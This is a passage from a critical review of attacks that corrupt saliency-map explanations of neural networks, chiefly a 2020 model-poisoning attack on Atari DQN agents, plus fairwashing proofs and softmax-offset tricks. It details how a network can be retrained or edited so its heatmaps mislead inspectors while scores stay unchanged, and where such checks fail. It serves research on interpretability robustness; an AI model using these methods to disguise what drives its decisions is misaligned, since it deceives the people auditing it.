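The absolute value and the square of the gradient are lowest at zero, where a small change to the pixel has no effect on the output. The exponential keeps falling as the gradient becomes more negative, so the loss is lower when a small increase in the pixel's value sharply reduces the output than when it has no effect.

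Suppose four parts of a Breakout screen have these gradients in the original network: ball 2.0, paddle 1.5, wall 0.5 and score display 0.3. With k = 2, the penalty applies to the ball and the paddle and comes to 7.39 + 4.48 = 11.87. Reducing both gradients to zero would lower the penalty to 2, and reversing them to −2.0 and −1.5 would lower it to 0.36.

The reversal hides the ball and the paddle only if the downloader ranks the pixels from the highest value to the lowest. The ball and the paddle then drop to the bottom, and the wall and the score display take the top two places. The top-k overlap, the share of the original k most important features that are still among the top k, falls from 100 per cent to zero. If the downloader ranks by absolute value instead, the ball and the paddle are still first and second, the overlap is still 100 per cent, and the downloader sees the same two bright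 areas as before.

Huai and colleagues define gradient saliency as a signed value but describe Jacobian saliency as an absolute value. For a plain DQN, the sign is the only difference between the two methods if both differentiate the Q-value of the chosen action. The attack could therefore in principle succeed against one saliency map and fail against the other, even though the downloader could compute both from the same gradients.

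The push towards negative values weakens as the gradient falls, because it is proportional to the exponential itself. It is more than 50 times as strong at a gradient of 2 as at −2. The Bellman error may also stop the network from reversing its response to something as important as the ball. Many gradients might therefore settle near zero or slightly below it, and those pixels would lose importance by either ranking. Huai and colleagues do not report how many of the original top pixels ended up with large negative gradients, which is needed to tell the two outcomes apart.

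The sign also affects which pixels the attack is meant to hide. If the original ranking is signed, pixels with strongly negative gradients never enter Pₜ. An enemy's shot in Space Invaders might be an example, if brighter pixels there mean more danger and a lower Q-value. The penalty would not apply to those pixels, and a downloader who looked at gradient magnitudes could still see them.

An attacker could avoid both problems by ranking the original pixels by absolute value and penalising exp(|Iⱼ|), which equals 7.39 when Iⱼ is either 2 or −2. Heo and colleagues' penalty would also work. Huai and colleagues do not explain why they chose the exponential without the absolute value. They use the same function in their separate attack through altered inputs, where it lowers the importance of the part of the screen that carries the noise.

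### A fixed region, and other algorithms

The top-k penalty says where the importance should not be, but leaves open where it goes. Huai and colleagues give no formula for their variant that sends it to a fixed region, and they do not test it. The natural choice is the location penalty from the 2019 experiment, with the DQN's saliency map in place of the classifier's:

λ₃ · 1/(T + 1) · Σₜ (1/d) Σⱼ (Iⱼ(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − mⱼ)²

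Here d is the number of pixels, and mⱼ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. Because this penalty is squared, it pulls unwanted gradients towards zero from both sides. The attacker would have to replace the 1 with a value that suits the scale of the network's gradients. The choice of region also matters, since a map that always highlights an empty corner would make many users suspicious. Highlighting the score display might arouse less suspicion, because Wang and colleagues found that an unpoisoned network's value map highlighted it on Enduro.

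Huai and colleagues also say that MPDRLI is "model-agnostic" and extends naturally to other reinforcement learning algorithms. Their poisoning experiments use only DQN and gradient saliency. They trained agents with A3C, an algorithm that produces a softmax policy and an estimate of the return, but they report no poisoning results for those agents.

The attacker could apply the same general method to A3C by adding a penalty on the map to the algorithm's usual loss, but the details are harder. A3C learns from the games its current policy plays, so the attacker could not simply reuse stored games from the original policy. The A3C network in the paper also has a memory that carries information from earlier frames, and a map of the current frame alone would miss that information.

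The softmax raises a further difficulty because action probabilities lack the natural scale that Q-values get from having to match the game's rewards. If a policy's probability for the chosen action approaches 1, the derivative of that probability shrinks at every pixel. The penalty on positive gradients would then fall even though the ranking of the pixels had barely changed, and the attacker would have gained nothing. Penalising the gradients of the scores that feed into the softmax might avoid this, though those scores have no fixed scale either. Ross and colleagues faced a similar choice with classifiers and got the best results by penalising the gradients of log-probabilities, summed over all classes.

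## The 2020 attack on Atari agents: what the experiments show

Huai and colleagues tested MPDRLI on Pong, Breakout and SpaceInvaders, using DQN agents and gradient saliency. They measured the poisoned policy's reward and how much its heatmaps overlapped with the original policy's. The reward hardly changed and the overlap was low, so they conclude that the attack works and that a downloader would miss it. However, the evidence on the heatmaps is thin, because the text gives only one figure for the overlap and there is no clean retrained policy to compare it with.

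### Set-up and scores

The games ran in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The network had three convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 units and one output per action. The learning rate was 0.0001. The main experiment used k = 706 (10 per cent of the 7,056 pixels), and another used k = 1,058 (15 per cent).

Huai and colleagues plot the rewards of the poisoned and original policies for all three games and describe the performance as "similar", with a "minor decrease". They give no average scores and do not say how many agents or episodes the curves represent. A drop of either 1 per cent or 10 per cent could count as minor, but a downloader might overlook only the smaller one.

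The paper calls the plotted quantity discounted reward, but the Breakout scale runs to 900. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned a point at every step would reach only 100. The plots therefore probably show ordinary game scores, which are what a downloader would check.

It is unclear from the text whether the policy is learning or only playing during the time steps on the horizontal axis, which runs to 25 million for Pong and Breakout and 20 million for SpaceInvaders. If it is learning, the poisoned curve should start near the top, because retraining begins with a policy that already plays well. A curve that climbed from the score of an untrained agent would mean that the network had learned the game from scratch with the penalty in place, which would be a different attack from the one in the paper and would require more training.

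The scales of the plots do not settle the matter. A Pong score is the points won minus the points lost in a game to 21, so an untrained agent scores close to −21. The labels on the Pong plot start at 0, the score of an agent that wins as many points as it loses. In Breakout and SpaceInvaders, however, untrained agents do score near the bottom of the scale. The paper's other attack involves no retraining, yet the paper also plots its rewards against time, over up to 10 million steps, so the steps may be steps of play. If they are steps of retraining, the attack required a lot of training, since Mnih and colleagues trained their original DQN agents on 10 million frames in all.

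### How far the heatmaps overlapped

Huai and colleagues let the original policy play a game and took a sequence of states from that game. For each state, they computed the top-k overlap between the two policies' maps, then averaged the overlap over different numbers of states, up to 99.

| Game | Reward | Overlap, k = 706 | Overlap, k = 1,058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | "Similar" | About 0.10, stated in the text | Plot only, scale to 0.45 |
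| Breakout | "Similar" | Plot only, scale to 0.45 | Plot only, scale to 0.45 |
| SpaceInvaders | "Similar" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two random sets of pixels | – | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The scale on the Pong plot at k = 706 ends at 0.15, a third as high as the Breakout scale. People usually fit a scale to their data, so the overlap was probably higher on Breakout than on Pong. Huai and colleagues say only that the maps in these other cases were also "significantly different" from the originals.

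Ninety-nine states is a small sample, especially if they were consecutive. Mnih and colleagues' agents chose an action every four frames in most games, and an Atari console shows 60 frames a second. At that rate, 99 consecutive states cover less than seven seconds of play, and many of the screens are nearly identical. The states also come from the original policy's game, whereas a downloader would look at maps from the poisoned policy's games.

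### What chance alone would give

The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. Mark 706 pixels on a screen of 7,056, then draw another 706 at random. Each marked pixel has a chance of 706/7,056 of being in the second set, so the expected number in both is

706 × 706/7,056 ≈ 70.6

which is 10 per cent of 706. For sets of 1,058 pixels, the expected share is 1,058/7,056, or 15 per cent. The standard deviation for one pair of random sets of 706 is about 7.6 pixels, so the share would usually fall between 8 and 12 per cent.

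On Pong, the poisoned map's top pixels matched the original's no better than random pixels would. That is good enough for the attacker, since the new map reveals almost nothing about the old ranking. But the penalty is meant to push down the pixels that originally ranked highest, so if it had fully succeeded, the overlap between the two maps' top tenths would have been close to zero. An overlap of 10 per cent is what one would expect if the gradients had become unrelated to the old ones for any reason. Possibly the penalty worked on the states in the attacker's substitute dataset but carried over poorly to new ones.

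The 10 per cent figure assumes that every pixel is equally likely to rank high, but real maps tend to favour some areas. If both networks placed all their top pixels in the same half of the screen, random choices within that half would overlap by 20 per cent, and 0.10 would then be lower than expected from unrelated maps.

The 10 per cent figure for chance also assumes that the network receives one frame at a time. A DQN has no memory, and a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so an agent that plays well probably receives several frames together. If the input was a stack of four frames and the ranking covered all 28,224 values, the overlap expected by chance would be 2.5 per cent, and the reported overlap would be four times that. Huai and colleagues put the total at 84 × 84 features, which supports the 10 per cent figure.

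The set of 706 pixels is also very large for Pong, where the ball and two paddles together cover roughly 30 pixels at this resolution. If all 30 stayed in the top tenth of both maps and the other 676 places went to random pixels, the two sets would share about 95 pixels, or 13.5 per cent. That is not far above the reported figure, and the downloader would still see the ball and paddles highlighted. A much smaller k or a count of how many of the ball's pixels kept their high rank would have tested for this. A heatmap would also have helped, but the only one in the paper comes from the other attack.

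### Would the maps have changed without the penalty?

The most informative missing comparison is with a policy given the same extra training but with λ₃ set to zero. Huai and colleagues compare the poisoned policy only with the untouched original, but any further training changes the weights and therefore the gradients. If the clean retrained policy still shared 60 per cent of its top pixels with the original, the penalty would be responsible for most of the fall from 100 to 10 per cent. If it shared 12 per cent, the penalty would have contributed almost nothing, and innocent retraining would change a downloader's map about as much as an attack.

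The gradient maps of image classifiers can differ greatly without any tampering. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of clean classifiers vary considerably with chance features of training, such as the random starting weights. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 most salient pixels in their gradient maps. The average intersection over union was 0.061, which corresponds to about 57 shared pixels out of 500, or 11 per cent. This figure allows a rough comparison with Pong.

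Ye and Farnia also compared two publicly available ResNet50 models from torchvision, which have the same architecture but were trained with different recipes. The pair scored 0.050, equivalent to sharing between 9 and 10 per cent of their top pixels. A clean Pong policy and its poisoned copy share about the same percentage, so that figure alone cannot distinguish the two pairs.

The comparison is imperfect in ways that favour Huai and colleagues. On the usual 224-by-224 input, 500 pixels are only 1 per cent of the image, so the clean classifiers agreed about ten times as often as expected by chance, while the Pong policies agreed no more often than chance. The classifiers were also trained separately, whereas MPDRLI starts from the original weights. A clean policy that was only trained for longer would probably stay closer to the original than two separate networks are to each other. The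 penalty therefore probably had some effect, but only the run with λ₃ = 0 could measure it.

Some of the disagreement between clean maps comes from noise in the gradient. When Ye and Farnia averaged the gradient over 100 slightly noisy copies of each image, the score for the two separately trained classifiers doubled to 0.122, which means their maps shared about 22 per cent of their top pixels. The same averaging on the Atari agents would have shown whether any of the original ranking remained once the noise was reduced.

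Flipped gradient signs could also account for some of the low overlap, because Huai and colleagues define gradient saliency as a signed value. The sign at a pixel can flip even when the policy is as sensitive to that pixel as before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlations between maps with and without absolute values. For some kinds of map, randomising a classifier's weights scrambled the signs and brought the signed correlation down to about zero. Reporting the overlap by absolute value would have separated sign flips from changes in sensitivity.

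Comparing two clean agents that had learned Pong separately would show how much variation between maps a downloader should expect. If such agents usually shared 50 per cent of their top pixels, a policy that shared 10 per cent with a trusted agent would stand out, but if they usually shared 12 per cent, the attack would be hard to spot by this method. In the second case, the clean maps would also depend heavily on accidents of training, so the attacker would be corrupting an explanation that was already less dependable.

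### Same score, different play

Two Pong agents can both win 21–0 while making different moves, so similar rewards do not show that the poisoned policy behaves like the original. Huai and colleagues describe each map as explaining the decision of the policy it comes from, but they do not report how often the two policies choose the same action in the same state. If the original moves up and the poisoned policy moves down, the maps may be derivatives of two different Q-values, and we would expect them to overlap less because they explain different decisions.

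Small changes in the weights could cause many such disagreements, because the best and second-best Q-values can be nearly equal, as Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest. An agreement rate would show how much of the change in the maps accompanied a change in behaviour, and measuring the overlap only in states where the policies agreed would remove the problem. The agreement rate would have to treat equivalent actions as the same. For example, some of the six actions in Gym's version of Pong are equivalent during a rally, because pressing the fire button while moving makes no difference.

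Huai and colleagues also did not test faithfulness, for example with the pixel-removal test that Heo and colleagues applied to a classifier. On an Atari agent, such a test could blur the pixels that each map ranks highest and record how much the poisoned policy's Q-values change. That would help to show whether the new map was false or the policy had changed what it relies on. The original map is a doubtful standard for judging the new one, since *Exploratory Not Explanatory* treats what people infer from even clean maps as hypotheses that need testing.

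A poisoned map for Pong is presumably false if it leaves out the ball, because a policy cannot reliably return a ball it does not track. This argument is weaker for SpaceInvaders, where the aliens, their shots, the shields and the player's position all carry useful information, and a retrained policy might come to rely on a different mix of them. Overlap figures are therefore missing for the game in which retraining had the most room to change what the policy relies on. Those figures would also have shown whether the penalty works on a crowded screen.

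Huai and colleagues base their claim that the attack is stealthy on reward alone. They did not test any detector, not even a comparison of the poisoned policy's gradient map with a perturbation map of the same policy. Such a test would have shown whether a downloader who checked more than the score could detect the attack.

### The attack on inputs and its theorems

Much of the paper concerns the other attack, UADRLI, which adds a fixed patch of noise to the screen during play and does not change the weights. In the reward experiment, Huai and colleagues limited the noise to 0.12 per pixel and applied it to a 40-by-40 corner, about a quarter of the screen. The agent's reward stayed close to normal when they used the patch at the 10 per cent of steps where the Q-values varied least between actions, but fell much more when they used it at the 10 per cent where the Q-values varied most. The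 evidence that this attack corrupts explanations is a single Pong screen, with a smaller 20-by-20 patch.

The paper's two theorems belong to this attack. The introduction suggests a wider scope: just after presenting MPDRLI, it promises results showing that the change in performance is "strictly bounded, which guarantees the difficulty to detect such attacks". Theorem 1 compares the original game with an altered one, in which each move plays out as if the screen really were the one with the patch on it. If V\* is the best return achievable in the original game and V₁\* the best in the altered one, then in every state

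|V\* − V₁\*| ≤ γRLε/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward for one step, ε is the largest change to any pixel, and L measures how quickly the game's next state becomes different as the current one changes. A second part of the theorem covers the case where the patch also alters the rewards. Theorem 2 takes the policy that is optimal in the original game, runs it for T steps in both games, and bounds the difference in its return.

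Neither bound includes the policy's weights. Model poisoning does not change the game or its screens, so ε is zero. Theorem 1 then shows only that the best achievable return is unchanged, which does not limit how far a poisoned policy may fall short of it. Theorem 2 assumes the same policy in the original and altered games, but model poisoning changes the policy.

The theorems guarantee little even for the attack on inputs. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.12, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 1,188 × L. Discounted returns in such a game lie between −100 and 100, so two of them can never differ by more than 200, and the bound adds information only if L is below about 0.17. Theorem 2 requires ε to be no larger than

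(1/max(L, l)) × (ω/(12 |S| T G))²

where l is the counterpart of L for rewards, ω is the loss one is willing to tolerate, |S| is the number of possible states and G is the largest possible return over T steps. Take a toy game with a million states, 100 steps, a largest return of 10, a tolerated loss of 1, and L and l both equal to 1. The permitted ε is then about 7 × 10⁻²¹. An Atari game has far more than a million possible screens, and the experiments used 0.12.

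The altered game is also a poor model of what the patch does. With a real patch, the agent sees a false screen and may choose a wrong action, but the game continues from the true screen. In the theorems, the agent chooses its action from the true screen and the game continues from the false one.

A guarantee that MPDRLI's poisoned policy performs well would have to start from the Q-values. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that if a network's Q-values are within η of the optimal ones in every state, then always taking the action with the highest Q-value gives a return at most 2η/(1 − γ) below the best possible. For γ = 0.99 that bound is 200η, so errors of 0.1 could lower the discounted return by up to 20 points. Retraining lowers the average Bellman error on the attacker's stored games, which does not ensure that η is small in every state. The reward curves are therefore the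 only evidence that the poisoned policy performs well.

### Replications and follow-ups

Searches up to late 2026 found no replication of MPDRLI and no direct follow-up. Cai's released code has no forks (copies that other users make to modify a project). Someone could still use the code to run the most important missing control, retraining without the penalty, by changing a single setting.

Later research has gone in other directions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers attacks that exploit explanations rather than corrupt them, such as using saliency to choose which parts of the state to disturb in a team of cooperating agents. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks on reinforcement learning, lists reward poisoning, environment manipulation, policy poisoning and adversarial policy training as areas of study beyond altered observations,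 but not attacks on explanations. In *Fostering Trustworthiness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024), Huai, first author of the 2020 paper, describes a different kind of attack, in which people who supply training data later send deceptive requests to erase some of it so that the model misbehaves afterward.

Xing and colleagues provide the closest independent support. Their retrained policies kept good task performance while the gradient maps changed, so the combination that MPDRLI needs is achievable. But they were trying to make the maps clearer, so their results don't show how well the same method works for making the maps wrong.

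## Why two models can act alike and be explained differently

Training corrects a network's output only on inputs that occur in the data, but a gradient map also measures how the output responds to changes that never occur there, such as a single pixel in a wall growing brighter by itself. Prompted by Heo and colleagues' experiment, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a second model can match the first on all the data and still have almost any gradient map an attacker chooses.

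### A loan model with a redundant input

In the simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants by a weighted sum of gender and income. Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and income ranges from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability of approval. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so an auditor who looks at it sees immediately that gender dominates.

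Now the bank adds the applicant's tax as a third input. Everyone pays 0.4 of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add any multiple of this quantity to the score without changing a decision. Anders and colleagues use a multiple of 1,000:

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1,000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1,000)

A woman with an income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax. Her score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 under the old model and −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85 under the new one. A man with the same income scores 0.95 under both. Her chance of a loan therefore stays at 30 per cent and his at 72 per cent, but gender's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, drops from 90 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

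The weight on gender is still 0.9. Because men and women can have the same income, the data determine the effect of gender, and the bank can hide it only by inflating the other weights. The new map is clearly misleading because it makes gender look negligible, even though changing an applicant's gender affects the decision exactly as much as before. Heo and colleagues could not show that the map for their income network was misleading.

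The two models give different scores only to impossible applicants. If a clerk mistypes the man's tax as 0.21, his score under the new model falls to −9.05 and his chance of a loan to about 0.01 per cent. A cautious bank would use a smaller multiple, such as 10 instead of 1,000. The weights are then (0.9, 4.1, −10), gender's share is 6 per cent, and the same error lowers the score by only 0.1.

### The theorem

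In the general case, the data manifold takes the place of the tax rule. Suppose each input has D values, but the real inputs form a smooth surface with only d dimensions. A curved sheet of paper in a room is such a surface, with d = 2 and D = 3. Someone who knows the temperature only at points on the sheet can work out how it changes along the sheet, but not how it changes away from the sheet.

Take any model g and any smoothly varying target map t. Anders and colleagues prove that there is another model that gives the same output as g at every point of the manifold, and whose gradient map h satisfies

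(1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

at each of those points. The theorem assumes that the manifold is smooth and includes its own limit points, and that the gradients of g have some upper limit. Anders and colleagues rescale both maps so that no score is larger than 0.5 in size, which leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. They also assume that d is much smaller than D, since otherwise the bound would allow a large error.

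The proof starts with a small patch of the manifold. In that patch, choose coordinates so that d of them, u, run along the manifold and the other D − d, v, measure the distance from it. Every v is zero on the manifold itself. If f(u) is the original model's output there, the new model is

F(u, v) = f(u) + Σᵢ tᵢ(u) vᵢ

The sum is zero on the manifold, so the output there is the same as before. Away from the manifold, the output changes at the rate tᵢ that the attacker wants. In the loan example, v is 0.4 × income − tax, and its coefficient is 1,000.

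A curved manifold usually needs many overlapping patches, so the proof blends their functions with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. All the functions agree on the manifold, so the blend has the right output there. The weights' slopes cancel because the weights' total is constant.

The new gradient matches the target exactly in D − d directions and must match the original gradient in the other d. Both scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of those d directions contributes a squared error of at most 1. The total squared error is therefore at most d, and the mean over all D directions is at most d/D.

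This last step requires the limit of 0.5 to hold for scores measured along the special coordinates, but a heatmap scores pixels. Suppose that all the pixels in a set of images brighten and dim together, so d = 1. The original gradient is 0.5 at every pixel and the target is −0.5. Any model that agrees with the original must respond in the same way when the whole image brightens, so its pixel gradients must add up to the same total. Its average squared error from the target is therefore at least 1, far above 1/D. The ratio d/D is better read as the share of directions that the data fix than as a guarantee about the heatmap a user sees.

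The theorem is also about smooth functions in general, so it does not prove that a network of a given size can represent the second model or that training will find it.

### Networks retrained to show the number 42

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues searched for the second model by retraining. Their loss is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs plus γ = 4 times the squared difference between the new network's explanation map and the target map. The method resembles Huai and colleagues' attack, except that it trains the network to match the original's outputs instead of minimising a Bellman error, and the attacker specifies the whole new map.

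The target was a picture of the number 42. The experiments used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and the larger VGG16 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They attacked gradient maps, LRP, gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients, which averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

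| Map attacked | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient × input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. That fits the results for the digit and clothing datasets, but on CIFAR10 accuracy fell by 0.39 to 0.94 points. The retrained networks' explanation maps scored about 0.8 for structural similarity to the target, an image of the number 42, where 1 means identical. The 42 also appeared in the maps for test images that the networks had not seen during retraining, and a single network could produce it under all three gradient-based methods.

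Retraining might also have changed how a network classifies, so these results alone do not prove that the changes lay off the manifold. But when Anders and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points away from the data, the original and retrained maps looked alike again. They needed about 30 dimensions to reconstruct the 784-pixel images of digits and clothing well, so d/D is about 0.04.

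Policies can also differ in this way without an attacker. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert driving a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. But gradient-based rankings of the ten input features differed among those 82 networks.

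The rankings the paper prints, which cover 21 policies, differ only modestly. All have the same five features in the top five, and the "done" flag always comes first. The other policies' rankings may vary more, because the paper prints only rankings that at least two policies share. The "done" flag presumably stays off until the episode ends, in which case it cannot help the taxi decide where to drive.

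Gross and colleagues also gave longer tasks to five of the policies that had acted identically on five-job tasks. With seven jobs, one policy always finished, one finished 94 per cent of the time, one 18 per cent, and two never did. As the manifold argument would predict, policies that agreed on the familiar task could still differ on others. Ordinary training seems to produce only a little of the possible variation, whereas an attacker can exploit it on purpose.

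### A Pong screen

Anders and colleagues do not discuss games, so these figures for Pong are only an illustration. About six numbers describe a state of the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for each paddle's position. A frame has 7,056 pixels, so the ratio of these numbers to pixels, d/D, is about 0.0009. The ratio is even smaller for a stack of four frames, which also shows the ball's velocity. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses images with a similar ratio, about 0.001. They are pictures of simple shapes with four varying quantities and 4,096 pixels.

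A tiny average error can matter on a map that is mostly dark. The bound for Pong allows a total squared error of 6 across the frame. A target map with a value of 0.5 on the roughly 30 pixels of the ball and paddles, and zero elsewhere, has a total squared brightness of 7.5, so an error within the bound could erase most of it.

The manifold also limits how an attacker can hide the ball from the map. If the Q-value changes smoothly as the ball moves, some pixels along the ball's edge must have a nonzero gradient, because those are the only pixels that change. But the attacker can give other pixels larger gradients. Suppose a wall pixel's brightness, e, is 0.5 in every frame. Adding 10(e − 0.5) to a Q-value changes nothing during play but gives that pixel a gradient of 10. If the attacker does this to enough wall pixels, they fill the top tenth of the map and push the ball out of it, much as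 tax and income displaced gender.

However, the assumption of a smooth manifold fits pixel games badly. In a smooth family of images, doubling a small movement doubles the distance between two images. Suppose a white square of 4 by 4 pixels sits on a black background. If it moves one pixel to the right, 8 pixels change and the distance is √8, or 2.8. If it moves two pixels, 16 change and the distance is 4.0, not 5.7. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) showed in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* that, because of this square-root pattern, families of images with sharp, moving edges have no slope at any point. When they approximated the directions along such a family for a moving disc, halving the scale turned the approximation by about 30 degrees. Pixels put a lower limit on the scale, but the approximation keeps turning until the scale reaches that limit.

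Wakin and colleagues note that the number of dimensions can also change suddenly when one object hides another. Something similar happens in SpaceInvaders whenever a shot appears or an alien vanishes, so no single value of d describes the whole game.

A game can show only a finite number of distinct screens, and training on isolated points does not determine any gradients. In principle, then, the attacker has even more freedom than the theorem implies. But a real network's output usually varies fairly regularly between neighbouring ball positions, so some of the theorem's constraint on the gradients probably still applies.

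### Adding the same amount to every action's score

An agent that chooses among actions gives the attacker another kind of freedom, which does not depend on where the data lie. A softmax policy converts a score zₐ for each action a into the probability

exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_c), with c ranging over all actions

Adding any function of the state, Φ(s), to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(Φ(s)), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same on every screen, including ones that could never appear. But the gradient of each score gains the gradient of Φ, and the attacker can choose Φ freely.

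Suppose a policy sees one ball pixel, b, and one border pixel, e, and gives its two actions the scores 3b and b. The attacker adds 10e to both scores. The difference between them is still 2b, so the policy chooses the same action as before. But the derivatives with respect to b and e change from (3, 0) to (3, 10) for the first action and from (1, 0) to (1, 10) for the second.

| Quantity | Before | Gradient | After | Gradient |
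|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of action 1 | 3b | (3, 0) | 3b + 10e | (3, 10) |
| Score of action 2 | b | (1, 0) | b + 10e | (1, 10) |
| Difference | 2b | (2, 0) | 2b | (2, 0) |

A map of the first score now gives the border more weight than the ball, although the border does not affect the choice. A map of the difference between the scores still shows only the ball. When b is 1, the policy picks action 1 with 88 per cent probability before and after the change, whatever the value of e.

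Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for classifiers. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried it on VGG19 without retraining. They multiplied the total activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps of the scores then highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps of the softmax probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas point out that anyone with access to a model repository could attempt this.

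Their version adds a connection to the network, which a careful reader of the code might notice. The attacker can edit existing weights instead. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how adding one constant to the weights from a feature to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but brightens or dims the heatmap wherever that feature is active. In a game policy, the attacker would look for a hidden unit that responds to the chosen part of the screen and raise its weight to every action by the same amount.

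Lerma and Lucas show that in ordinary softmax training, the derivative of the loss with respect to an offset added equally to every logit is zero, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. A downloader who trained the policy further would therefore not remove the offset unless the training also penalised large weights.

Perturbation maps are also vulnerable if they use the scores, as Greydanus and colleagues' maps do. Suppose a blur reduces a pixel in the example from 1 to 0.5. At the ball, the two scores fall by 1.5 and 0.5, so the pixel's importance is ½(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.25. At the border, both scores fall by 5, so the importance is 25. Comparing a gradient map with a perturbation map of the same scores would not expose the offset, because both would highlight the border.

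Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "implementation invariance" among the properties people want from explanations. It means that models that compute the same function should receive the same map. Gradients have this property only for the output being differentiated. The altered and original policies compute the same probabilities but different scores, so only maps of the probabilities must agree. For the same reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-removal tests measure changes in probabilities or accuracy rather than scores.

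If an honest network's scores can have any gradient, it is puzzling that their maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also come to reflect how typical an image is of each class. When they trained a ResNet to strengthen this link on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its maps became clearer but its accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Training to weaken the link made the maps noisier. A clear map may therefore show more about what typical images look like than about how the network tells classes apart.

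### Why Q-values are harder to shift

A DQN also picks the same action if every Q-value in a state rises by Φ(s). But a Q-value has to predict a return, and the Bellman error penalises a wrong prediction. Once training has copied the new weights into the target network, the gap inside the Bellman error changes from δ to

δ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The offset leaves the gap unchanged only if Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) at every step. The last step of an episode has no next state, and the target there, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the reward alone, so Φ must be zero. The condition then makes Φ zero at every earlier step that leads to the end. If the border in the example flashed between 0 and 1 during play, an offset of 10e would change the gap by −10 when the flash ended, giving a previously perfect Q-value a squared error of 100.

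However, an offset that is zero on every real screen has no drawback for the attacker, because it leaves the Q-values on those screens unchanged. If the border's brightness e is always 0.5, the attacker can add 10(e − 0.5) and get the same gradient of 10. In a DQN trained on the true rewards, an offset with no drawback therefore has to rely on inputs that never vary, like the tax rule in the loan example.

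Small offsets with steep slopes also add little error. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a ripple, ε sin(mx), which changes a classifier's loss by at most ε but its gradient by as much as mε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, a similar ripple in a Q-value could add a slope of 10 while changing the Bellman gap by less than 0.02. Accurate Q-values therefore do not guarantee accurate gradients, although a network might struggle to learn such a fine ripple.

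The Bellman error limits the attacker only if the attacker trains on the real rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward never changes the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that this subtracts Φ(s) from each correct Q-value. An attacker could therefore obtain a different map without changing the score, either by training on false rewards that favour the same moves or by adding an offset to a finished DQN. A downloader could notice a large offset by comparing the Q-values with the returns the agent earned, but not by checking only the score.

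A saliency map of the difference between two actions' scores cancels any term added equally to both. DiffGradCAM applies this idea to classifiers. The map does not cancel a term that the attacker adds to only one action's score. If the border value e is 0.5 on every real screen and the attacker adds 10(e − 0.5) only to action 1's score, the added term is zero on those screens and the policy acts as before, but the gradient of the difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10).

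## What saliency maps of clean game agents show

Corrupting a saliency map does harm only if the clean map would have given the downloader true information. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested whether clean maps of Atari agents give such information. They found that people infer more from the maps than the maps support, although one of their results suggests that a clean map can still point to an input that matters.

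### Claims that researchers based on maps

Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained what the agent was doing. Only three came with any further experiment. The table divides the claims by kind of map, including attention maps, which come from networks with a built-in component that weights parts of the screen.

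| | Jacobian | Perturbation | Object | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Claims that explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims with a further experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

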